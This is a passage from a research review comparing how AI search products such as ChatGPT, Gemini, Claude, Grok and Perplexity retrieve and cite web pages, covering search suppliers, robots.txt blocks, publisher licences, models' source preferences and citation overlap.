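ChatGPT and Grok both gathered more than 40 results per prompt, ChatGPT by getting more results per query and Grok by running more queries. DeepSeek's per-query figure is again the least certain, because queries are missing from its exported chats.

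The results also came from different websites. Reddit and YouTube led the lists for ChatGPT and Grok and ranked high for DeepSeek, but neither was among Claude's leading domains. The published comparison covers only each platform's ten leading domains, so Reddit or YouTube pages could have appeared lower on Claude's list, although Amani and colleagues describe both sites as "completely absent" from its search. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media and shopping platform, was prominent only for DeepSeek.

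Users of the four products asked different questions, which may explain part of the difference in leading domains. But the leading domains also differed in the API test, where every model received the same 1,000 prompts. The ten leading domains supplied 21.3% of ChatGPT's results in the donated conversations and 47.8% of GPT-5.3-chat's results in the API test. For Grok, the shares were 32.3% and 29%.

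Access may be one reason the systems differ in how they cite Reddit. Chen and Koudas did not download Reddit pages for their study because the site disallows automated access. OpenAI has had real-time access to Reddit's data under a 2024 partnership, according to Search Engine Land's *Inside ChatGPT’s retrieval stack*. A search service without such an agreement might have few Reddit pages to return. That would fit Claude's results, but Amani and colleagues did not test this explanation.

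A website's share of the search results can be very different from its share of the citations. In Chen and Koudas's study, GPT-5.4 nano often retrieved Reddit threads but seldom cited them. Reddit received 2.2% of GPT-5.4 nano's citations, compared with 13.1% of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's.

### Which search engines ChatGPT uses

Gemini sends its queries to Google Search. OpenAI uses several engines for ChatGPT and has only partly described them. Its launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT search*, mentioned outside search providers and content that publishers supply directly. OpenAI says on its current help page that ChatGPT ranks results by "multiple factors" but doesn't list them.

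The search engine ChatGPT uses can depend on the type of customer account. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* names Bing as an engine that may receive queries from those business and university accounts. ChatGPT for Healthcare accounts do not use Bing.

Until 21 July 2026, the data that ChatGPT's website sent to the browser labelled each search result with the internal name of its supplier. The French search consultancy RESONEO studied 1,249 answers from July 2026 in *What ChatGPT pulls, what it shows, what it cites* (2026), and 760 of them carried these labels. RESONEO concluded that "labrador" meant OpenAI's own index, while "bright" and "oxylabs" meant results copied from Google.

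To reach that conclusion, the team sent the same queries to the public search engines. About one in three of the pages labelled "bright" appeared on Google's first page, but only one in twenty appeared on Bing's. The "labrador" pages matched neither engine's results, and about a quarter of their titles were longer than 75 characters, the length at which Bing cuts titles off.

After OpenAI removed the labels, the consultancy RESONEO identified the suppliers from the length and format of the results. It reports that this method is right about 98% of the time. Its co-founder published the August figures in a Search Engine Land article.

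| ChatGPT mode | Month (2026) | From OpenAI's own index | From Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, Instant | July | 63.6% | 34.7% |
| Paid, Thinking | July | 23.6% | 74.6% |
| Free, Think | August | 74.7% | 25.3% |
| Paid, Thinking | August | 24.7% | 75.3% |

In August, ChatGPT's free Think mode and paid Thinking mode retrieved nearly the same number of pages for the same prompts (35.3 and 33.9 per conversation), but mostly from different search engines. Paid ChatGPT takes more of its results from Google, so an auditor might find more overlap with Gemini when using a paid ChatGPT account than a free one.

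These shares depend heavily on the questions. About half of the July questions were about news, which made Google's share of the free Instant results unusually high. When RESONEO used free accounts to ask about stable facts, almost every result came from OpenAI's index. For live information, such as the score of last night's game, about half came from Google.

The supplier also affects what the model can read about a page, so two systems could retrieve the same page and give their models different information about it. Results from OpenAI's index came with the full title and about 200 characters from the start of the page. This extract was the same for every query, and some extracts were more than a month out of date. Google's results had shorter titles and about 160 characters of text, sometimes taken from the summary that publishers write for search engines.

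RESONEO sells search consulting, and its figures rest on its own reading of undocumented labels. *ChatGPT search result providers*, by Peec, a company that tracks visibility in AI search, supports part of that reading. A Peec employee chose a website with no search traffic and, on certain days, asked only ChatGPT about it. Google's traffic report for the site showed a spike on those days, which suggests that ChatGPT was searching Google.

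Peec also reports that Microsoft has confirmed supplying search results to both ChatGPT and Copilot through a service called Web IQ. The two products may still cite different pages, as they mostly did in Tannenbaum's audit, because each writes its own queries and ChatGPT also has other suppliers.

RESONEO found no Bing results on its own accounts. But Jérôme Salomon of the software company Oncrawl, who shared findings with the team, recorded many Bing results in June on a ChatGPT Team account, a plan for workplaces. A matching free account showed none on the same day. This fits OpenAI's statement that business accounts may use Bing. Two colleagues could therefore get different sources from ChatGPT if one uses a personal account.

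### How much retrieval explains

Chen and Koudas measured how much a page's citations depend on the search engine and how much on the page itself. From 24 June to 21 September 2026, they sent their 651 questions about American home internet to GPT-5.4 nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Perplexity's Sonar. They collected 143,249 answers with 396,188 citations.

Internet providers' websites made up 64.3% of GPT-5.4 nano's citations but only 16.8% of Gemini's, which were mostly to third parties.

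The researchers compared each page only with other pages on the same website, because a popular website attracts citations for reasons unrelated to how a page is written. Across all websites, pages with a list of frequently asked questions had 18.1% more citations than pages without one, but when compared with pages on the same website, they had 3.4% fewer, a difference that could be due to chance. The lists had seemed to help because they were more common on websites that were already popular.

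Chen and Koudas scored each page by calculating log₂(1 + c), where c is the page's citation count, and subtracting the average of these logarithms for its website. If a website has two pages with 3 and 15 citations, their logarithms are 2 and 4 and the average is 3, so the pages score −1 and +1. They then tested how much of the variation in these scores they could predict.

They first tried 14 properties of the pages, including length, age, headings and how closely the text matched the questions. Pages whose best paragraph was one standard deviation closer to a question had 15.5% more citations across the three systems. But for GPT-5.4 nano, all 14 properties together explained only 2.8% of the variation within websites.

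To see what the search engine contributed, Chen and Koudas sent the questions again through the API, 13 times on 11 days up to 7 October. GPT-5.4 nano retrieved an average of 26 pages per question and cited 3. For each page, they counted how often the search retrieved it and how often it ranked in the top five. These two counts explained 32% of the variation in the earlier citations (95% confidence interval 24% to 42%). When they shuffled the retrieval records among pages of the same website, the figure fell to 0.05%.

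The 32% measures how well the later searches predicted which pages of a website GPT-5.4 nano had cited more often, not the share of citations that retrieval caused. Some connection was inevitable, since the model cites only pages it has retrieved. The important result is that retrieval predicted citations much better than the pages' own properties did.

Retrieval may contribute more than measured, because the replay came after the main collection and search results change over time. The same retrieval records explained 14% of the variation in citations from the first two weeks but 42% in citations from the last days.

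The ranking is harder to explain. GPT-5.4 nano's search ranked pages slightly higher when their meaning was closer to that of the queries (a correlation of 0.20), and matching keywords mattered even less (0.08). Most of the order depended on signals the researchers could not observe.

Links from other websites may matter more to one provider than to another. Chen and Koudas found that a page with one standard deviation more linking websites had 33.7% more citations from Gemini but only 3.7% more from GPT-5.4 nano. However, they counted the links after collecting the citations, so some of the links could have resulted from the pages' visibility.

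The model's prior knowledge also predicted which websites it cited. When GPT-5.4 nano searched, 47% of its citations went to websites that it also recommended for the same question without searching. The figure was 25% when the researchers compared the citations with its recommendations for a different question.

### Why a Google ranking is a poor guide

Chen and Koudas also looked past the top ten results when they sent the models' own queries to Google and Bing. Of the pages that GPT-5.4 nano retrieved, 97% were missing from Google's first 50 results and 99% from Bing's first 30. But 51% of the retrieved pages came from a website that had at least one page in Google's first 50.

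Gemini searches through Google, but 93% of the pages it cited were also missing from Google's first 50 results. The researchers collected the public results from a US location within two days of the replay, so a difference in time or place is unlikely to explain this. Google may rank pages differently for Gemini than for people, but the researchers couldn't test that.

The result is hard to reconcile with the overlap of 0.16 that Grossman and colleagues found between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Google Search in December 2025. For lists of about nine pages, that means roughly a quarter of Gemini's sources were on Google's first page. When Chen and Koudas searched Google for the original questions, at most 0.6% of the cited pages were in the top ten. The studies used different Gemini models and different questions, and were at least seven months apart. Until someone runs both models on the same questions,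 it is best to apply the 93% only to Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on questions about home internet.

The figure for OpenAI may not apply to all of ChatGPT either. GPT-5.4 nano's results matched neither Google nor Bing, just as RESONEO found for OpenAI's own index. The paid Thinking mode takes most of its results from Google, so its sources should match Google's more closely. This could explain why an older test, described in PPC Land's *ChatGPT uses Google search despite official Bing partnership claims*, found that ChatGPT's results were most similar to Google's.

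Chen and Koudas tested small, cheap models on commercial questions. The 32% figure applies only to GPT-5.4 nano, the one model whose ranked search results they could log. They also used APIs, and Jiang and colleagues found that OpenAI's API was a poor substitute for ChatGPT's website.

They repeated the analysis on 55 questions about software for architects and builders. Retrieval explained 30% of the variation and page properties explained 10%. With only 629 pages to compare, that difference could have been due to chance.

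### How publishers block AI systems

A search engine can't return a page's full text if its crawler never reads the page. Publishers set rules for crawlers in a robots.txt file, which names crawlers and lists the parts of the site each may visit. Crawlers can ignore these rules. Some sites also use protection services from companies such as Cloudflare and Akamai, and OpenAI warns advertisers that these services can block its crawlers.

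The main providers use separate names for separate purposes, so a publisher can refuse to let a company train models on its pages but still appear in that company's search results. OpenAI documents the first three names below, and Grossman and colleagues describe Google's rules for the fourth.

| Name in robots.txt | Purpose | Stated effect of a block |
|---|---|---|
| OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT search | ChatGPT leaves the site out of its search answers but may still show it as a navigational link |
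| GPTBot | Training OpenAI's models | No effect on ChatGPT search |
| ChatGPT-User | Opening pages at a user's request | The block may not apply |
| Google-Extended | Training Gemini and providing sources for its answers | No effect on Google Search or AI Overviews |

Anthropic has separate crawlers for training (ClaudeBot) and search (Claude-SearchBot), according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*. The same page reports that about 13% of 668,523 websites had rules for AI crawlers in September 2026.

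Google offers no equivalent block for AI Overviews. A publisher can keep its pages out of them only by removing those pages from Google Search altogether, and few publishers can do without the traffic Search brings.

Access rules can also change. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that on 9 December 2025 OpenAI removed wording that had committed ChatGPT-User to following robots.txt. Since then, publishers can't rely on blocking all three of OpenAI's crawlers in robots.txt to stop ChatGPT from opening a page when a user asks about it.

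Chen and Koudas found that robots.txt blocked OAI-SearchBot from 7.1% of the pages GPT-5.4 nano cited, and blocked Googlebot, the crawler for Google Search, from 19.9% of those Gemini cited. This doesn't prove that the companies ignored the rules. The researchers checked robots.txt when they downloaded the pages, after the systems had cited them, and some publishers may have added a block in between. A provider can also get content through a partnership, as OpenAI does with Reddit, and robots.txt would not show it.

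Some pages are hard for AI search systems to read because they need JavaScript, code that runs in the browser, to display their main text. Chen and Koudas found that 11.5% of the pages they downloaded were like this. Gemini cited these pages 10.6% less than others on the same websites. GPT-5.4 nano cited them 6.8% less, but that difference could have been chance.

### Whether blocks change citations

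Grossman and colleagues found 21 well-known publishers, including the New York Times, the BBC, Reuters and Nature, that Gemini 2.5 Flash never cited, although Google Search and AI Overviews each returned every one of them for at least 20 queries. Gemini also never cited Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Yelp or Tripadvisor. All of these sites block Google-Extended, and Google appears to respect the block.

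AI Overviews also cited sites that block Google-Extended less often than Google Search returned them, although the block doesn't apply to AI Overviews. The researchers compared sources for the same query and accounted for each site's popularity and subject. But the result is an association in data from two days in December 2025, and sites that block AI crawlers may differ from other sites in ways the study didn't measure, such as charging for access or showing search engines less text.

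There is also evidence against a general penalty for blocking Google-Extended. When Grossman and colleagues asked about American politicians, AI Overviews cited the New York Times, which blocks Google-Extended, more often than Google Search returned it.

The BBC has tried to stop AI companies from using its content, and four AI search systems cited it at very different rates in *Revealed* (2026), a report by the British think tank IPPR. The report compared the systems on 100 news queries with personalization turned off. Google showed an AI Overview for 61 of those queries.

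| System | Answers that cited the BBC |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0% |
| Gemini | 0% |
| Google AI Overviews | 52.5% |
| Perplexity | 36% |

AI Overviews cited the BBC in about 32 of 61 answers and Gemini in none of 100, a difference that chance can't plausibly explain. Both are Google products that search through Google, but Google-Extended applies only to Gemini. This is strong evidence that the BBC's block matters, though it is indirect because IPPR did not measure citations before the block was introduced. It also agrees with what Grossman and colleagues found on thousands of other queries.

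*AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Perplexity cited the BBC often, while ChatGPT did not cite it at all. Perplexity did so even though the BBC blocks its crawlers and had threatened legal action against the company in 2025 for using its content without permission.

### Whether licences change citations

Some publishers have licensed their content to AI companies, usually for payment. The evidence that these licences lead to more citations is weaker than the evidence on blocks. In IPPR's test, ChatGPT cited the Guardian, which has an agreement with OpenAI, in 58% of its answers. Reuters and the Financial Times, both on OpenAI's list of partners, were also among its four most-cited news sources. ChatGPT cited the Telegraph in 4% of answers and the Daily Mail in none.

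But the Guardian was also the most common source in Gemini's answers, at 53%, and IPPR doesn't mention any agreement with Google. The newspaper is large and free to read online, which might be enough to explain both figures. The Independent, ChatGPT's third most-cited source, was not among the partners OpenAI named at launch.

In Yang's study of news citations from early 2025, OpenAI's models relied on Reuters and the Associated Press, both OpenAI partners, far more than Perplexity's did. The agencies' general popularity doesn't easily explain this gap, but OpenAI's search engine might have favored them even without a licence.

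RESONEO looked for signs of special treatment for licensed publishers in OpenAI's index and found none. Results from hundreds of outlets without a licence had the same format, length and freshness as those from OpenAI's partners. Search Engine Journal notes that this supports a correction by another analyst, Suganthan Mohanadasan, who had first thought the index was largely closed to smaller sites. A publisher therefore doesn't need a licence to be in the index, but RESONEO's comparison doesn't show whether licensed publishers rank higher or receive more citations.

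If licences do affect citations, the differences between providers will probably vary by country. An interviewee in the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies* said OpenAI appears to sign one agreement per country, usually with the largest publisher, while Google signs a few more and Amazon and Microsoft are trying a marketplace approach. A direct test would track how often a provider cites a publisher for several weeks before and after the two sign an agreement, and compare that with how often providers without an agreement cite the same publisher.

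## Tracing differences to the model's choice among retrieved pages

ChatGPT and Gemini might cite different pages even if they received the same candidates. Researchers test this by giving several models the same list to choose from. In most of these experiments, models from different providers choose largely the same items.

### Eleven models, one set of papers

*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model received 120 prompts, half asking for a short literature review and half for a position piece. Each prompt came with 30 papers drawn at random from a pool of 120 real papers on knowledge distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one), and the model could cite at most ten of them.

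The titles and abstracts were real, but the researchers invented the authors' names, assigned new publication years at random, and hid the journals and citation counts. A model therefore couldn't favor a paper for its fame unless it recognized the abstract. The limit of ten also mattered, because in pilot runs without it, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices looked no different from random ones.

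The researchers measured the share of all citations that went to a model's twelve most-cited papers, the top tenth. If every paper received the same number, that share would be 10%. Random choice gives a higher figure because some papers come up more often by luck. To find out how much higher, they replayed every prompt 150 times with the same 30 papers and the same number of citations, but picked the cited papers at random. The top tenth then received 15.6% of citations, or about 16 per paper instead of ten.

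In the real answers, the top tenth of papers received between 23.3% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 30.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of citations. Each paper appeared in about 30 prompts, so random choice would have left almost none uncited. But the number of papers a model never cited ranged from 2 of the 120 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 20 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The models also favored the same papers. For each model, the researchers calculated how much more or less often it cited each paper than chance would predict, then correlated these figures between models. The average correlation was 0.77 between two OpenAI models, 0.79 between two Google models and 0.83 between two Anthropic models. It was only slightly lower, at 0.63 to 0.70, between models from different providers. These correlations are corrected for random noise; without the correction, the average for all pairs falls from 0.71 to 0.65. All eleven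 models cited 2.5% of the papers they were choosing from. If they had chosen independently, all eleven would have cited only about five papers in a million.

The leading models shared about twice as many citations as expected by chance. Two random lists of ten from the same 30 papers have 3.3 in common on average, so these models agreed on six or seven of their ten citations, a Jaccard overlap of between 0.4 and 0.5.

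To test whether any informed reader would choose the same papers from those abstracts, Alemohammad and colleagues gave eight experts 53 of the prompts, with the same papers and the same limit. The experts' top tenth received 18.9% of their citations, almost exactly the 18.7% expected by chance for this smaller set. On the same prompts, the models' top tenth received 24.5% to 31.9%. The models had written whole reviews while the experts only picked papers, but the models' citations were still concentrated when they too only picked papers.

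One person completed 41 of the 53 prompts, so the comparison is closer to a test of one expert than of eight. It could also have missed a preference up to about 7.5% as strong as the average model's, by the researchers' estimate. The comparison is still fair evidence that the models agree on something other than obvious relevance. The models tended to favor papers about core methods and pass over applications, such as a paper on detecting objects in 3D.

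GPT-5 mini's preferences seemed to depend on an abstract's content and hardly at all on its wording. They barely changed when other models reworded all the titles and abstracts. The invented surnames and years carried no information, yet they accounted for about 5% of the variation, most of it from the surnames.

But the agreement may not extend to every kind of text. In a later stage, eight OpenAI and Google models chose from lists that also included papers written by the models. Their preferences correlated at 0.68 for the real papers but only 0.20 for the model-written ones. The models might have similar preferences among published papers, which they may all have seen in training, and agree much less about new pages.

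### Which websites the models favor

Most web pages show who published them, unlike the papers in that experiment. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of the publisher with 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers. Twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash but not Claude, used the same search service, Tavily. Each model wrote its own queries, read the titles and extracts that came back, and selected the results it would recommend.

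To control for product quality and list position, the researchers compared only items from different websites that met the same requirements, and rotated each list so that every item appeared once in every position. All twelve models favored Walmart, selecting its items 11 to 25 percentage points more often than those of an average website. Ten favored Booking.com, and half avoided its competitor Expedia. Among the four most common websites in each of the three categories, the models had opposite preferences only for Amazon and eBay, which GPT-5.4 nano avoided and some others favored.

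These preferences could outweigh quality. Song and colleagues paired items in which one met one fewer requirement than the other, and examined the cases where a model selected only one of them.

| Source of the worse item | Source of the better item | Model selected the worse item (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Favored website | Avoided website | 68% |
| Neutral website | Neutral website | 19% |
| Avoided website | Favored website | 2% |

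The listed requirements can't cover everything a buyer cares about, so a favored shop's items might have been better in ways the researchers didn't measure. To rule this out, they swapped the website labels on pairs of equally suitable items and left the text unchanged. In all three categories, every model selected an item more often when it carried the favored label, by 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points.

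Training can produce such a preference. The researchers invented pairs of shop names and trained three small models to pick the better of two products. In one version, one shop's name appeared with the better product in 80% of the examples. When the two products were equally good, the trained models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time, up from about 50% before training. Providers whose training data contain similar associations would have models that favor the same websites.

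*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) compared how twelve models from six developers rank the same sources. Each model received pairs of texts that had the same meaning but named different sources. Models with strong preferences ranked the sources in much the same order. The smallest models agreed less with the others, mainly because they had little preference at all.

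Two of the twelve models came from the same Llama base model but had different later training, and their preferences differed markedly. This suggests that providers' models could still diverge even after learning from the same web pages, since each provider does its own later training.

Source preferences also depend on the subject. The models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health, but 19% when it was computer vision. Khan and colleagues also tested the models on real news coverage of 3,855 events, using three articles per event from outlets with different political leanings. Swapping the outlets' names changed which articles the models picked, and telling the models not to favor any outlet made little difference.

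A model's preference for a real publisher may reflect what it has learned about that publisher's accuracy. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) removed this influence by inventing both the sources and the facts. They showed thirteen downloadable (open-weight) models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or product. The models generally trusted government agencies most, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Agreement between the models' rankings was 0.74, where 1 means identical rankings.

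When the social media user's table appeared twice, all thirteen models switched from the government's version to the repeated one, even though the second copy came from the same account. One search engine might return three copies of a claim where another returns one, so two models with identical preferences could choose different sources. But Schuster and colleagues measured which of two answers a model accepted, and a search system that accepts one version may still cite both.

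### Where models choose differently

The order of the candidate sources affects some models more than others. For each of 100 questions, Chen and Koudas gave GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite the same eight sources and rotated their order. GPT-5.4 nano cited a source in 60% of its answers when that source came first and in 43% when it came last. Gemini's rate stayed between 57% and 59% at every position. Two models can therefore cite different sources from the same list because one is more likely to cite those near the top.

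The models may also treat certain kinds of website differently. Compared with other pages at the same rank in GPT-5.4 nano's search results, Reddit threads had 0.30 times the odds of being cited, and brands' own pages had 1.71 times the odds. The lower odds for Reddit help explain why it received a much smaller share of GPT-5.4 nano's citations than of Gemini's. Gemini's API doesn't reveal its ranked candidates, so the same calculation isn't possible for Gemini.

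Brand names clearly affected both models. In another test, Chen and Koudas wrote descriptions of five products for each of 60 questions and either showed or hid the brand names. For GPT-5.4 nano, showing the names changed the top three products 2.1 times as much as repeating the same prompt did. For Gemini, it changed them 3.3 times as much. The internet provider Spectrum appeared in GPT-5.4 nano's top three 33 percentage points less often with its name shown.

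The names still affected the models' rankings even when the prompt stated that the names had been assigned at random. GPT-5.4 nano put the same description in its top three 80% of the time under one name and 39% under another. The largest gap for Gemini was 18 percentage points.

Showing publishers' names had a much weaker effect, only 1.3 times that of repetition for GPT-5.4 nano and 1.6 times for Gemini. Song and colleagues found large effects when they swapped website labels, but the websites in their shopping test were the shops selling the products, whereas the publishers here had only written about them. A shop's name may suggest something about price or service that a magazine's name doesn't. Models in the shopping test relied less on the shop's name when the researchers added a price missing from the listing, which fits this explanation.

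The influence of the candidate pages also depends on how well the model knows the subject. Chen and colleagues compared AI systems with Google's top ten. In a separate experiment, they had GPT-4o rank items such as family cars or Toronto law firms from a set of web extracts, then changed the extracts in two ways. The table shows how many places an item moved on average.

| Change to the extracts | Well-known items | Lesser-known items |
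|---|---|---|
| Shuffled their order | 2.30 | 4.15 |
| Swapped the names of two items throughout | 2.60 | 4.63 |
| Shuffled their order, with an instruction to use only the extracts | 1.52 | 0.46 |

GPT-4o relied more on its memory for well-known items. On average, 16% of the items it ranked didn't appear in any extract. For cars, the figure was 6% for Toyota but 73% for Infiniti, so GPT-4o often recommended Infiniti with no retrieved evidence. The experiment used only one model, so it can't show how providers differ. But it suggests that differences in candidate pages will change an answer more when the subject is obscure, and differences in training will matter more when the subject is familiar.

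One comparison from a real search product also points to the model's choice. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the collection of user conversations that Jiang's and Yang's studies drew on. Two Perplexity models in that collection, sonar-pro-high and sonar-reasoning-pro-high, used the same search module. The second, which reasons before it answers, cited more blogs and community sites and fewer Wikipedia articles.

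This is weaker evidence than the experiments. Only two of the 13 models answered each user's question, so the two Perplexity models mostly answered different questions. They may also have sent different queries to the shared module and so received different candidate pages. Both models date from early 2025.

### How many retrieved pages each system cites

Systems also differ in the share of retrieved pages they cite. Amani and colleagues calculated this share for each product in the conversations users donated and for each provider's model in the API test.

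| Provider | Product, donated conversations | Model, by API |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13.3% | 10.6% |
| Anthropic | 19.9% | 39.7% |
| xAI | 1.8% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek | 34.1% | Not reported |

Grok's 1.8% is probably not a fixed trait of xAI's models, since Grok-4.3 cited 25.5% through the API. The product's instructions, the older models in the donated conversations, or the way Grok's exported chats record links could explain the gap.

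Citation rates this far apart limit how much two systems' citations can overlap, even if nothing else differs. Suppose Grok and DeepSeek retrieved the same 40 pages and cited them at the rates found in the donated conversations. Grok would cite about one page and DeepSeek about 14, so their Jaccard overlap could be at most 1/14, or about 0.07.

On all four platforms, the cited pages came from more popular websites, on average, than the search results as a whole. This fits the shared preferences found in the experiments, but popular websites may also rank higher in the results or have more useful pages.

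Two answers can also share sources that don't appear in both citation lists. Amani and colleagues found that the citation directly after a claim supported it in only 30% to 46% of cases. As described earlier, another 14% to 53% of claims in ChatGPT, Claude and Grok matched only pages the system had retrieved but not cited. If ChatGPT and Claude both took a fact from the same government page but only Claude cited it, an auditor would count a disagreement. Nobody has measured how often this happens between providers, but the systems could overlap more in what they read and use than in what they cite.

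### Whether most of the difference arises before selection

In these experiments, models from different providers make similar choices from the same list of pages. Yet their products' citations hardly overlap, which suggests that the products give their models different lists. Most of the divergence would then arise before the model chooses, in the queries, the index or the ranking.

The conclusion holds even if the models don't agree at all. Suppose ChatGPT and Perplexity received the same 73 pages, about as many as GPT-5.4 Thinking gathered per question in Jiang's study, and cited 18 and 10 of them at random. They would share 2.5 pages on average, for a Jaccard overlap of about 0.10. Tannenbaum's audit found an overlap of only 0.0055 between the two. For the overlap to be that low with the same list, each model would have to avoid the pages the other chose, and none of the experiments found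 opposite preferences on that scale.

A simple model gives a rough idea of how different the lists must be. Suppose systems A and B each retrieve 40 pages and cite ten. Of the pages that both retrieve and A cites, B also cites a quarter if the systems choose independently, and about 60% if they agree about as well as the leading models did on the blinded papers. The table shows the resulting Jaccard overlap.

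| Candidates in common, out of 40 | Independent choices | Strong agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.013 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.008 |

Tannenbaum's average of 0.0079 for all pairs of systems would mean that two providers' lists share only one to three of their 40 candidates. Two runs of GPT-5.3 Instant would share about 19 of 40 if their candidates overlapped by the 0.303 that Jiang measured. Run-to-run variation could therefore account for more than half of the difference between two providers' lists, but not all of it.

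The estimate has the same limits as Tannenbaum's audit, which was small and may have understated the overlap in pages. If the true overlap were 0.0265, the figure for domains, the systems would still share only three to eight of 40 candidates.

Containment, the share of the shorter citation list that also appears in the longer one, averaged only 0.021 in the same audit. It would be much higher if the systems were simply citing different numbers of pages from similar lists.

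A more serious objection is that choosing among blinded papers on one research topic is unlike choosing among web pages. The web mixes shops, forums, newspapers and official sites, and the models agreed far less on unfamiliar text. Song and colleagues partly answer this objection, because their models chose from real search results and still favored the same websites. The column for independent choices addresses the rest by showing that even models with unrelated preferences would overlap far more than the real products do if they had the same candidates.

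The argument also fits Chen and Koudas's finding that retrieval explained 32% of the variation in GPT-5.4 nano's citations within websites, although that result covers only one system.

The model also contributes to the differences that arise before it selects pages, because it writes the search queries, and GPT-5.4 nano often adds brands from its training data. The stages can't be separated completely either. GPT-5.4 nano is more likely to cite a page when the search engine moves it from last place to first, so some of what looks like the model's preference is an effect of the ranking. For particular websites, selection may matter more than the overall figures suggest, as it seems to for Reddit.

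The most direct test is to change the search engine while keeping the model the same. Selvam and Ghosh ran a GPT-5.4 agent with three search services and found that it answered different questions correctly with each. Their result shows that the engine changes the evidence a model receives, but the number of correct answers doesn't measure how much the citations overlap.

A fuller experiment would run two models with each of two search engines, using fixed queries, and compare the citations from all four combinations. None of the experiments described here did this. If the argument is right, two models using the same engine should cite many of the same pages, while one model using two engines should cite mostly different ones.

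## Judging what different sources mean for the reliability of an answer

If ChatGPT and Gemini cite different pages for the same question, both answers may still be right, or both may contain the same mistake. How much the difference matters depends on whether the answers also differ, whether one system's sources are better, and whether the cited pages support what each answer says. A system can cite good sources that don't support its answer.

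### Whether different sources lead to different answers

Answers usually differ less than their sources do, at least in the topics they cover. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary Google results with five AI search systems from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity, using 4,706 English queries in September 2025. The researchers used a language model to identify the concepts in the results for each query, then calculated what share of them each system mentioned. Average coverage ranged from 71% for GPT-4o with optional search to 78% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google's first ten results also covered 78%.

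The number of sources an answer cited had little to do with how much it covered. GPT-4o with optional search averaged 0.25 links per answer because it mostly answered from memory, while AI Overviews typically cited about nine pages.

Two answers can cover the same number of concepts without covering the same ones. If each mentions eight out of ten concepts, they may share only six. On average, the concepts in the AI answers overlapped with those in Google's results by 60% to 68%. Overlap was lowest for vague queries such as "what is an example of inequality?", where each system could use a different example.

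Sources matter more when the facts have recently changed. On trending searches, GPT-4o with optional search covered 51% of the concepts, compared with 72% for the version that always searched. When asked about the boxer Ricky Hatton's cause of death, the optional-search version wrongly reported that he was alive.

Two answers can also cover the same concepts and reach opposite conclusions. Kirsten and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions, then repeated them after five minutes and after a day. Depending on the system and its settings, between 9% and 28% of the answers changed between yes, no and mixed. Google's AI Overview said that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre, then said five minutes later that it does. If two providers give opposite answers, asking each again is therefore a useful check before attributing the disagreement to their sources.

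Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that, within one system, runs that share more sources give only slightly more similar answers. When ChatGPT used the same search query for the same prompt, the lists in two answers had an average similarity of 0.819 if the cited domains were the same and 0.774 if they were not. But two sets of domains counted as different even if only one domain had changed. Different providers often cite no domains in common, and their answers can disagree consistently, as Perplexity's did with the others' about folk sports in Karnataka.

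*Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared systems whose sources differed much more. In June and July 2026, the researchers sent 500 queries to Google and the Chinese search engine Baidu, in English and in Chinese, then compared Baidu's Chinese overviews with Google's overviews in both languages. The websites cited in any two of these three sets of overviews had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.008 to 0.034, while the answers to matching queries had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.81.

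That similarity score reflects the general meaning of a text, so an answer with one wrong date or dose can still score highly. Li and colleagues also warn against linking the two results, because they pooled the websites across all queries but compared the answers one query at a time.

### Whether some providers cite better sources

No provider does best on every measure of source quality. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored cited pages on several qualities. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) measured how many cited sources came from websites with a good record for accuracy. Chen and colleagues measured the age of the pages, and *Synthetic Sources?* estimated how many were AI-generated.

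| Provider | Quality score out of 100 | Credible sources | Median age of pages about electronics | AI-generated sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 89.1 (GPT-5), 81.5 (GPT-4o) | 71% (GPT-5), 75% (GPT-4o) | 80 days (GPT-4o) | 7% (ChatGPT) |
| Anthropic | 81.3 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Not tested | 62 days (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Not tested |
| Google | 79.4 (Gemini 3 Pro) | Not tested | Not tested | 15% (Gemini) |
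| Perplexity | 78.5 (Sonar Pro) | 86% (website) | 90 days (Sonar Pro) | 9% (website) |
| Microsoft | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 28% (Copilot) |

These studies came out between October 2025 and May 2026, and the providers have released newer models since. The rankings may have changed, but the disagreements between the measures are still informative.

**Overall quality.** Jin and colleagues collected 3,996 sources from 12 systems, using 100 questions ranging from shopping requests to disputed issues. A language model scored each page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. Three concern the content: relevance, factual accuracy and objectivity. The other five are freshness, clear ownership, a named and qualified author, the website's reputation, and a readable layout. The content scores count one and a half times as much as the others, and the researchers scale the weighted average to a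 maximum of 100.

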